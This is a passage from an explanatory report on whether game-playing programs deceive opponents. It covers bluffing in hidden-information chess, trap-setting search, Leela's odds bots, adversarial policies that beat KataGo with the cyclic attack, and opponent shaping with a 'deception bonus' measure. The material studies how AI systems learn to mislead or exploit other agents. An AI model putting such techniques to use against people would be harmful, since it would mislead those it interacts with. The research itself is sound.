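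To find a bluff like the bishop's capture, a program has to consider what the opponent doesn't know. Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess pessimistically assumed that the opponent could see the whole board. A bluff can't succeed against such an opponent, so these programs had no reason to try one. Obscuro's search includes positions that, as far as the program can tell, the opponent might believe to be the real one. That comes closer to representing the opponent's beliefs than anything DeepNash's researchers describe.

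Obscuro, however, looks for near-equilibrium moves against everyone instead of modelling particular opponents. This occasionally makes it lose through what look like beginner's mistakes. Of 10,000 games it played against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side because a player had left the king open to a queen it couldn't see. In the shortest, White made the rare queen move from the opening position mentioned at the start of the report, Black advanced a pawn instead of blocking the attack, and White captured the king on the third move.

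Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these games probably contain no mistakes, because "bluffs must sometimes get called". If White seldom makes the queen move, Black can do better on average by sometimes ignoring the danger than by always guarding against it. This risk is needless against a weak opponent, whom Black would probably beat anyway, but Obscuro still takes it, so even the weakest player can sometimes beat it by making those same moves.

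## Can a program set traps in a game with no hidden information?

Obscuro's capture with the bishop worked because Black could not see White's queen. In ordinary chess, both players see every piece, so Black can go wrong only by misjudging the position. A program that predicts such a mistake can set a trap, a move that is worse than another against best play but better against an opponent who is likely to err. Most chess programs never do this deliberately, because they assume the opponent will play well.

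Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, explains that a chess program usually assumes its opponent chooses moves the way it does and never makes a mistake. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a safe draw and a risky move, the risky move loses to one hard-to-find reply and wins against all others. If the program has found that reply, it assumes the opponent will find it too, so it takes the draw whether it faces a beginner or the world champion.

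Against the beginner, the trap may be the better choice. Chess tournaments award 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If the opponent finds the right reply with probability p, the risky move scores on average

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p,

so it beats the draw whenever p is below one half. Against someone who finds the reply one time in five, it is worth 0.8 of a point instead of 0.5. Its minimax value is still 0, because that value takes no account of p.

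More generally, if the safe move is worth s points, setting the trap is better when p, the chance that the opponent finds the reply, is below 1 − s. A nearly winning player, with s at 0.9, should set the trap only if the opponent is more than 90% likely to miss the reply, while a nearly lost player, with s at 0.1, can set it even if the opponent is 85% likely to find the reply. If every other move loses, setting the trap cannot lower the player's expected score.

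Lai considers it risky to count on mistakes, partly because a reply that the program scores as a mistake may not be one. The estimate of p can also be wrong. A program that estimates p at 0.3 when it is really 0.8 gives up a safe half point for an average of 0.2.

### Programs that expect mistakes

Some researchers dropped the assumption of a perfect opponent, and *Searching with Opponent Models* (Donkers, 2003) reviews their methods. In 1983, Reibman and Ballard modelled an opponent with a fixed tendency to make mistakes. Their formula weights the opponent's best reply by 1, the second best by 1 − P, the third best by (1 − P)² and so on, where P measures the opponent's reliability. With P at 0.6 and three possible replies, scaling the weights to sum to 100% gives probabilities of about 64%, 26% and 10%. Donkers objects that this ignores how difficult the position is. The best reply gets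 the same 64% whether it is an obvious recapture or a quiet move that only a grandmaster would find, so a program using the formula can't distinguish good traps from bad ones.

Speculative play, which Uiterwijk and Van den Herik proposed in 1994, takes some account of how difficult a position is for the opponent. Suppose two positions are both drawn with correct play, but in the first only one of the opponent's moves holds the draw, while in the second nearly all of them do. A fallible opponent is more likely to lose the first, so the program adds a bonus to that position's value, up to a limit that the programmer sets. Jansen had earlier used a more cautious version, in which the program uses difficulty only to choose between moves that are equally good against best play, so setting a trap does not worsen its result against a perfect opponent.

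Opponent-model search gives the opponent a separate evaluation of each position. Two groups developed it independently in 1993, one in Haifa and one in Maastricht. Donkers illustrates it with a small example. The program can play a quiet move, which leaves it with an advantage of 7, or a speculative one, to which the opponent has two replies:

| Reply to the speculative move | Program's estimate of its own advantage | Opponent's estimate of the program's advantage |
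|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |

The opponent tries to minimise the program's advantage. By the program's estimates, the second reply is best for the opponent, so minimax gives the speculative move a value of 6 and the program plays the quiet move. By the opponent's estimates, the first reply is best, so opponent-model search predicts that reply, gives the speculative move a value of 8, and plays it. The program gains 1 over the quiet move if its model of the opponent is right, and loses 1 if the opponent evaluates positions as the program does.

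Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993), in *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search*, wrote that a fallible opponent "may be outwitted by anticipating his errors", using moves that need not be optimal by minimax. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, extended the opponent model to include the opponent's own model of the program. Gao, Iida and colleagues, in *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search*, had the program deliberately choose a worse line to exploit an opponent who looks less far ahead than it does.

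Gordon and Reda's Trappy Minimax, from 2006, also exploits a difference in depth, and it needs little extra computation to model the opponent. Chess programs commonly search one half-move ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out, and the early scores indicate how the position would look to someone who stopped sooner. Fang, Chi and Jian, in *A Trappy Alpha-Beta Search Algorithm in Chinese Chess Computer Game*, describe a case in which one of the opponent's replies looks excellent at depths 3 to 9 but bad at depth 10. For such a reply, the program calculates a "trappiness" between 0 and 1, which measures how likely the opponent is to miss the danger, and a profit, which is how much better the program does than if the opponent had played its best reply.

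Suppose the program's best ordinary move is worth 7, and a trap guarantees only 6 but yields 16 if the opponent falls into it. The profit is 10. With a trappiness of 0.5, the quality of the trap is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The program adds a fraction of that quality to the guaranteed value. If the fraction is 30%, the trap scores 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, which is more than 7, so the program plays it.

Fang and colleagues added the method to a faster search for Chinese chess and tested it against ordinary search at equal depth. It won 62% to 69% of the games according to their table but more than 80% according to their text, so the size of the advantage is unclear. They also note that an opponent who searches every line more deeply than the program will not fall for its traps.

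Donkers, who wrote a doctoral thesis on opponent-model search, concluded that the method was useful in far fewer cases than researchers had hoped. A program almost never knows exactly how its opponent evaluates positions, and if it guesses badly, it will fall into its own traps.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

The best modern examples are versions of Leela Chess Zero that give "odds", which means they start the game with a piece missing and should lose against perfect play. They model human players in general instead of one opponent in detail. Volunteers have run them since late 2023, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games on the website Lichess.

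*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds that Leela won easily against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives results at rook odds from fast online games against grandmasters in the world's top 50 and from slow games against a mixed field with an average rating of 2166. Leela did less well in the match recorded in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, against Benjamin, who had helped to train Deep Blue.

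| Missing piece | Opponent | Thinking time | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Benjamin | Classical (slow) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem field | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

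Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, fared no better in fast games. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he lost to Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds and by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, and drew a match of very fast games with Leela playing without a queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on his home computers.

At first the bots relied on a setting called contempt. In older programs, as Donkers explains, this was just the score at which the program would accept a draw. A programmer could set it so that the program avoided draws against weak players even when it stood worse. Leela's version adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss as though Leela had a rating advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives a setting of 450 for the knight-odds bot. On the usual Elo formula, a player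 rated 450 points higher should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−450/400)) ≈ 0.93

per game from an even start. Without such an adjustment, a program that is a knight down against an assumed equal rates almost every move as losing, and has little reason to keep the game complicated. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* suggests that contempt mainly helped by producing reasonable openings and avoiding forced exchanges.

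It worked less well when more pieces were missing. Leela's network had learned from normal games, and when its bishops were gone it seemed to evaluate positions as if they were still there. So volunteers trained new networks on odds games. Kaufman and Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, describe the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates human players, such as Maia. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns strong play for one side and human play for the other. It needs only 100,000 to 500,000 games because it starts from a network that already plays well.

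In self-play, the value function's estimate for a trap falls towards 0 once the opponent, which is the same program, learns the right reply. Against the human-like network, the estimate stays near 1 − p because the network keeps missing the reply about as often as a human would.

Some of the resulting moves look terrible. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, a move that a player of Leela's own strength would probably punish. It also shows Leela steering the game into odd pawn structures that few humans have experience with.

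When Leela declines an exchange, though, it may be following sound strategy for a player who is behind. A commenter in the thread about Nakamura's match argued that Leela plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest and would do worse against other programs. Kaufman disagreed. A player with 8 units of material against 9 is better off than one with 4 against 5, so the side with less should avoid even exchanges against any opponent.

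### Why more search made the bots worse

A chess program normally plays better when it searches more positions. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that the Leela odds bots stopped improving at about 800 positions per move when missing a queen, 10,000 when missing a rook and 20,000 when missing a knight. Beyond those limits they began to play like ordinary strong programs, which are worse at odds chess.

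The cause is the search's assumption about the opponent. Leela's search, like the one that found Move 37, tries moves more often when they turn out well, and it does this for the opponent's moves too. A longer search therefore improves both Leela's own moves and the replies it predicts from the human. In Mcgowan's words, the search "eventually refutes itself", because it finds the one reply that defeats a trap and then rejects the trap as if the human were sure to find that reply too.

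The limit is lower at queen odds than at knight odds, probably because the opponents are weaker. A grandmaster who plays Leela at knight odds will find many of the replies that a longer search finds, but someone who needs an extra queen to make the game even won't find many of them.

Joshi's method, search-contempt, treats the two sides differently. On Leela's own turns, the search works as before. On the opponent's turns, it works as before only until it has tried a set number of replies. It then freezes the share of attempts each reply has received and picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

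Suppose the limit is 10 attempts. When the search reaches it, 7 attempts have gone to a natural capture that loses, 2 to a retreat that also loses, and 1 to the only good reply. An ordinary search would then shift almost all of its later attempts to the good reply, and the trap's estimated score would fall towards 0. With the shares frozen, the good reply gets only one attempt in ten for the rest of the search, so Leela's estimate stays near 0.9 and it plays the trap instead of taking a draw. The frozen shares fix p at 0.1 in the earlier formula, and further search improves only how well Leela punishes the mistakes.

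Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: wins | Search-contempt: wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Leela's superior strength can't explain the difference within each row, because both versions searched the same number of positions. The versions differed in how the search modelled the opponent. Joshi also reports that search-contempt added about 150 rating points against humans online. He doesn't describe how he measured this, but Kaufman, who tests each change before using it, also calls the improvement major.

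The method can cause blunders. In one of Joshi's examples, the program played itself with the limit set at only 5. White could have kept the game level with a rook move. Instead it pushed a pawn, reaching a position that the network rated as even at first glance (0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a longer search rated as nearly lost (−0.82). White's model of Black assumed only a brief look at the position, but Black was the same program and could search 1,000 positions before replying. According to Mcgowan, the current bots use part of their search to consider ordinary replies and avoid such blunders. The developers have also considered giving the simulated human a separate search, an idea from the attacks that researchers trained against KataGo.

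Human players face many difficult choices in one game. A player who finds the right reply 95% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of finding thirty in a row. An extra rook allows for some errors, but not many. According to Leela Chess Zero's account of the Jerusalem event, nobody won at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Typically, Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, then won through the opponent's further small errors.

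More time to think helps the human avoid such errors. Leela's results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. This gap of almost 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual estimate of about 500 for the difference between fast and slow human play. But the opponents were very different, and Leela tends to get higher ratings against stronger players, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much Leela depends on its opponents' haste.

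Some handicaps also allow only the best players to beat the program. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a version that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with one of the highest ratings in fast chess, had a winning score, 20 to 14. Leela often closed the position so that its opponent could not make progress without giving back material, and human wins took more than 70 moves on average.

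### Does a trap deceive when everything is on the board?

A trap in Trappy Minimax is deceptive in the wide sense of the word, by the conditions in the earlier section on deception. The opponent believes a reply is good when it is bad. Fang and colleagues describe such an opponent as "tricked into thinking" so. The program gains from this false belief, and would gain nothing if the opponent saw the refutation. It also chooses the move for this reason, because the bonus depends on how much better the reply looks after a short search than after a long one.

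The objection that a chess program signals nothing false doesn't seem decisive. A bluff in poker misrepresents a hidden card, whereas a chess move doesn't represent anything, and the opponent has all the information needed to work out the truth. But if customers misread a clause in a contract because the drafter worded it for that effect, we would say they were deceived, even though every term was on the page.

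A better objection is that the program may predict the opponent's replies but not their beliefs. Search-contempt's frozen shares record how often the opponent will play each move, but not why. A player may choose a losing capture because it looks strong, or may know the position is dangerous but play the capture because it's the first legal move they see with two seconds left. The second player has no false belief about the capture. The same applies to speculative play, which prefers positions with few good replies. Such positions are difficult, but an opponent can choose a bad reply without being deceived.

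Opponent-model search comes closer to representing a belief. In the example above, it stores the opponent's estimate of 6 next to its own estimate of 8, and chooses the speculative move because the two differ. Leela's odds networks might contain something similar after learning how humans play, but their moves alone aren't enough to tell. Leela also has no model of the particular person it is playing, and plays as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. As a result, when it is behind, it often allows a draw by repetition, even against weaker players it would probably beat if the game went on.

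A trap, like an equilibrium bluff, can work even when the opponent knows the program's policy. Leela's developers explain publicly how the bots work, and strong players still lose to them. But good enough calculation removes the value of a trap and not of a bluff, because even a perfect opponent can't see the hidden card.

It therefore seems reasonable to call a trap deceptive when it offers a reply that looks good but is bad, and the program chose the trap for that reason. Making the game hard is not deception by itself. Leela's search doesn't distinguish between the two, because misleading an opponent and exhausting one both raise its expected score. In Jerusalem, its opponents lost through deep complications, sometimes under time pressure, and the results don't show how often they were misled and how often they failed to find the right move.

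## What does training against an opponent teach a program to do to it?

What a program learns to do to its opponent depends on whether the opponent can change. Leela's odds networks could learn to set traps because their training opponent, an imitation of a human, never improved.

Adversarial learning is training in which one program gains from another's failure. Rock, paper, scissors shows how much the opponent matters. In self-play, a program plays copies of itself that improve as it does. A copy that favours paper soon loses to one that favours scissors, so the only policy that another copy can't learn to beat is to choose all three at random, equally often.

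Suppose a fixed opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The program should always play paper, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average score of 0.1 per round. An opponent who noticed this could win every round by playing scissors, but a fixed opponent won't change how it plays.

Finally, suppose the opponent learns in a simple way, by always playing whatever would have beaten the program's previous move. If the program plays paper, the opponent plays scissors next, so the program should then play rock. The opponent then plays paper, and the program should play scissors. The program can win every round after the first this way, because each of its moves also determines the opponent's next move.

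### What self-play leaves out

In self-play, a program constantly tries new strategies and keeps the ones that work. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver describes the result as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. But a strategy only has to work against the program's own current version.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised versions of self-play lead to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Real training may instead cycle. A program that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each version beats the one before without any overall progress. Self-play may also miss some positions. If neither copy ever builds a certain shape on the board, neither loses a game by misjudging it.

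A policy's exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain from these gaps. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent would beat the game's minimax value, so it is 0.1 for the player who favours rock and 0 for one who chooses evenly. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but researchers can find a lower bound by freezing a program, training an attacker against it, and measuring how often the attacker wins.

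### The goalkeeper that fell over

An attacker trained this way is called an adversarial policy, after the 2019 paper *Adversarial Policies* by Adam Gleave and colleagues. They attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs for two-player contests. The robots had learned by self-play against older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

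In one contest, a penalty kick, the attacking program controlled the goalkeeper and learned to fall to the ground and stay there without trying to block the ball. The kicker, which could score against a normal goalkeeper, then often failed to shoot properly. The kicker's network received the position of the goalkeeper's body as part of its input, and a goalkeeper collapsed on the ground was unlike anything in its training.

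Researchers often say that such an attack "fools" or "tricks" its victim. These words are also common in work on image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture can make a network mislabel it. They usually mean only that an input produced a bad output, and don't imply that the network believed anything or that the attacker meant to mislead it. It is hard to say what the kicker's false belief would be about.

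In these contests, making the opponent fail is the same as winning, but that isn't true when players share an interest. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which the attacker aims to lower the score it shares with a partner. The attacker collects no coins, and every partner scores zero however well it plays. This attack reveals nothing about the partner's weaknesses, so the paper proposes a method that only allows attackers whose play would make sense with some possible partner.

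### A search that contains its victim

The simulated robots were worse than humans at their tasks, which might be the only reason they were easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, which was far stronger than any human player.

The attackers learned much as KataGo itself does, but they played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on data from their own turns. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search instead picked replies at random, using the probabilities that KataGo's own network gave them. The attacker could run this network on any position but couldn't examine its inner workings.

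Suppose KataGo can save a large group of stones with only one move, and its network gives that move a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would soon find the move and rate the attack as lost, at −1. The attacker's search meets the saving move in only 2% of its attempts, so it rates the attack at

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96.

This resembles the frozen shares in Leela's search-contempt, but the attacker gets its predictions from the actual opponent instead of a guess about human players. The predictions are still imperfect, because KataGo normally searches before it moves, and the search may lead it to a different move. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's whole search on each of its turns. This version is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo searches.

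An untrained attacker would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so training began against early versions without search and moved to stronger ones whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

The first attacker trained this way won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed too early. The computer scoring rules it was trained on give a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones, so the attacker was ahead when it passed in reply. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

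They trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It learned the attack on ring-shaped groups mentioned at the start of the report, which they call the cyclic attack. It also works without the rule:

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
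| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five still-winnable positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search a billion positions from each, but it chose a losing move every time.

The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. Researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors relationships to become rare among very strong Go players.

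### How the ring closes

A player in Go captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues analysed one of the attacker's wins move by move. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would have agreed. On move 20 the attacker began a tactic that left it with a small, apparently dead square group in one part of the board. It played most of its other stones near the edges, which gave KataGo the centre.

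From move 74, the attacker gradually surrounded KataGo's stones in that area, leading KataGo to connect them in a ring. At any time before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and the attacker's next move made the capture unavoidable.

In these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Its developer, David Wu, suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble evaluating groups that loop round and connect to themselves. Such groups are normally very rare, so the mistake would seldom lead to a loss in self-play.

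The attack is long-horizon, since about 170 moves separate the start of the tactic from the decisive move, but the attacker doesn't calculate that far ahead. Letting it search more than 600 positions per move didn't help, and may have made it slightly worse. As with AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice, the attacker's long-term play seems to come mainly from what the network learned about which positions lead to wins.

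The attack also changed in response to what KataGo could foresee. Midway through training, the attacker relied on capturing large groups that KataGo could still save until just before the capture. This worked against KataGo without search, but almost never when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Later, the attacker began to set up rings that, several moves before the capture, KataGo could no longer save. Wang and colleagues found that the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive move in 25 wins against KataGo with a modest search, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 wins against KataGo searching 10 million positions. Part of this gap may arise because a deeper search defeats the more obvious attacks, but that probably isn't the main reason, because the attacker still won about three quarters of its games against the deeper search.

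Humans can copy the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone.

### Defences that stop only the last attack

In December 2022, Wu began using positions in which the cyclic attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough to win all 50 test games against the original attacker while searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The attacker began winning again with a slightly different ring, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

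Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins | Kind of attack |
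|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | "Gift" |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | Ring |
| Ring and gift positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | Ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Ring |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Ring |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Ring |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. The mistake is odd because the network's input includes which moves the rule forbids.

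After nine rounds, the defended program could beat all the attackers it had trained against. But an attacker it had not trained against beat it 81% of the time, using less than 5% as much training compute as the defended program. That attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions, so the defence did help. The successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human would find these differences subtle and could defend against all of the attacks equally easily, but the program seems to have learned each kind of ring separately.

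KataGo's convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that it had learned a local way of judging whether a group was safe, which didn't work for larger groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move, but new attackers still beat it with rings.

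Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But those games were a fixed set of attacks, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack takes relatively little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching the program to resist them. Training a new attacker against the mixed network would be a fairer test.

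Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this vulnerability, because when a program only meets an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning, training gives it little incentive to explore strange shapes. They suggest training against a much wider range of attackers, or using methods that aim for an equilibrium, like DeepNash's. Neither approach has yet produced a Go program known to withstand new attackers.

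### Was KataGo deceived?

KataGo plays as though its ring is safe when it isn't, so by the behavioural test described earlier, it has a false belief. The attacker wins because of that belief, and the attack fails once KataGo judges the position correctly. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake after searching 1,600 positions. When they let it search 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten.

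Training also selected the attacker's moves for this effect. Its reward depended only on beating KataGo, and its strategy has little merit against anyone who understands rings, as the games against the novice show. Like most traps, the strategy exploits a weakness the opponent already had, and the attacker learned to steer the game towards it.

It is less clear that the attacker represents what KataGo believes. The attacker's search contains KataGo's policy network, which predicts KataGo's moves but not the reasons for them. In four of ten losses that Wang and colleagues examined, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but let KataGo save it. In some of these games, the attacker modelled KataGo without its search, and so wrongly predicted that KataGo would continue to ignore the danger. The more computationally intensive version of the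 attacker, which simulates KataGo's search, found the right move. That simulation includes KataGo's estimates of who is winning, which comes close to representing its belief, although the attacker uses only the resulting move.

The collapsing goalkeeper seems to exploit a fault in its opponent rather than deceive it, like someone who gets free drinks by kicking a vending machine in the right place. The same is probably true of the passing attack, since KataGo without search plays straight from its policy network and doesn't use its estimate of who is winning. The cyclic attack is deceptive in the wide sense, because KataGo's mistake depends on an estimate that guides its search, and correcting that estimate protects it. But this evidence gives no reason to think that the attacker has any general understanding of how to mislead. It was trained against one program, and without further training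 it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs.

### Changing what the opponent learns

A frozen KataGo makes the same kind of mistake in every game, but an opponent that is still learning will adjust, and a program can take advantage of the adjustment. Acting to influence what such an opponent learns is called opponent shaping.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed an influential method for this called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary program improves its policy as if the opponent's policy will stay the same. LOLA predicts the opponent's next learning step and takes into account how its own policy will affect that step. If x is the program's policy, q is the opponent's, and V is the program's average payoff, ordinary learning changes x to increase

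V(x, q),

while LOLA changes x to increase

V(x, q + Δq),

where Δq is the change that the opponent's learning will make to q, and it depends on x.

The first of Ahmadi and colleagues' games from the start of the report can show the difference. In that game, X earns the program nothing and Y earns it 1 against L or 10 against R, while the opponent earns 1 by answering X with R or Y with L. Suppose the opponent currently plays R 10% of the time. After a batch of games, it compares the average payoffs of its two moves and changes the probability of R by half the difference:

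| How often the program plays X | How often the opponent then plays R | Program's payoff if the opponent had not learned | Program's payoff after the opponent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.76 | 1.12 |

An ordinary learner goes by the third column and plays X less often, while a program that shapes its opponent goes by the last column and plays X more often. To a spectator, the second program seems to be training itself to play a useless move.

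Shaping an opponent need not involve misleading it. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Ordinary learners ended up betraying each other, while two LOLA learners usually learned to cooperate and to punish betrayal. Each LOLA learner therefore taught the other how it would actually respond.

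LOLA looks only a short way into the opponent's learning. Chris Lu and colleagues' M-FOS, or "model-free opponent shaping", treats a long stretch of the opponent's training as a single game. Each step of this game is a whole round of play followed by an update to the opponent, and the program's return is the sum of its results over the entire stretch. The program can therefore learn to lose early games, as the pool shark does, if what the opponent learns from them improves the program's later results.

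### Measuring the gain from deception

A program that shapes its opponent may gain by planning ahead, by misleading, or by both. Ahmadi and colleagues separate these with the deception bonus:

deception bonus = best total from any sequence of moves − best total from any announced mixture.

An announced mixture is a fixed set of move probabilities that the opponent knows and plays its best reply to. A program can get the resulting score without misleading anyone about its policy. The opponent is again the record-keeper from the start of the report, which picks the reply that would have scored the most in total against the program's past moves and breaks ties in a fixed order.

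Over 100 rounds of the game with X and Y, a greedy program, which makes the best move for the current round, always plays Y and earns 100 points. Alternating between X and Y earns 500, and announcing a mixture close to half and half earns almost as much. So almost all of the 400-point gain in this game comes from planning ahead rather than from deception.

The version of matching pennies in which the opponent may sit out works out differently. The program wins 1 whenever the two choices differ. Suppose it alternates, starting with tails:

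| Round | Program's earlier moves | Opponent | Program | Program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Heads | Tails | 1 |
| 2 | 1 tails | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 tails, 1 heads | Sits out | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 2 tails, 1 heads | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 tails, 2 heads | Sits out | Tails | 0 |

Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat. Over 100 rounds, the program earns 1 in the first round and 1 in each of the 50 even-numbered rounds, for a total of 51. No announced mixture earns more than 0, so the deception bonus is the full 51.

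The program doesn't need to plan ahead to get it. It only has to predict the opponent's next choice and make the best reply, so the greedy program also earns 51. In the rounds when the opponent sits out, both of the program's choices earn 0, and either one will tempt the opponent to guess again. The two games show that each explanation of a strange move can hold almost entirely without the other:

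| Game, over 100 rounds | Greedy play | Alternating | Best announced mixture | Deception bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 100 | 500 | Almost 500 | Almost 0 |
| Matching pennies with sitting out | 51 | 51 | 0 | 51 |

The opponent in matching pennies is right that the program plays heads half the time, but it wrongly treats the next move as a random draw from the past ones. In round 4 it predicts tails because tails has been slightly more common, even though the program is certain to play heads.

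Another game from Ahmadi and colleagues adds a third move, an ambush, which takes a prize from the opponent if the opponent sits out and otherwise earns nothing. Suppose the prize is 10. The program plays tails and then heads, winning 1 each time. In round 3 the opponent sits out, and the ambush takes 10 from it. Sitting out then looks so bad on the opponent's record that the opponent guesses in every later round. The program can predict each guess, so it wins all the remaining 97 rounds and finishes with 109. The best announced mixture still earns almost nothing. Because the prize can be any size, the deception bonus has no upper limit.

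In some games, a program can deceive its opponent only by planning a very long way ahead. Ahmadi and colleagues construct one in which the opponent exposes itself to a single large loss only when the running totals for all its other replies are exactly zero. Each of the program's preparatory moves changes these totals by a different prime number and brings no gain of its own. With the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the program has to play the corresponding moves 1,155, 770, 462, 330 and 210 times to balance the totals, so it makes 2,927 apparently pointless moves before the one that brings a gain. These moves are both long-horizon optimisation and part of a deception.

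Other games have no deception bonus. If one reply is best for the opponent whatever the program does, no sequence of moves can make the opponent choose a different one.

These results depend on an opponent that only counts past moves. The sequence that works best against this record-keeper, alternating tails and heads, would be among the worst against an attentive person, who would notice the pattern and win every round by matching each move. The record-keeper follows a fixed rule even though its choices change from round to round, so a program that knows the rule can exploit it much as the attacker exploited a frozen KataGo. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite earlier research on learning rules that limit a program to what it could earn by announcing its strategy. Against an opponent using one of these rules, the program gains nothing by deception, however far ahead it plans.

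## Do programs deceive when the game lets them signal and talk?

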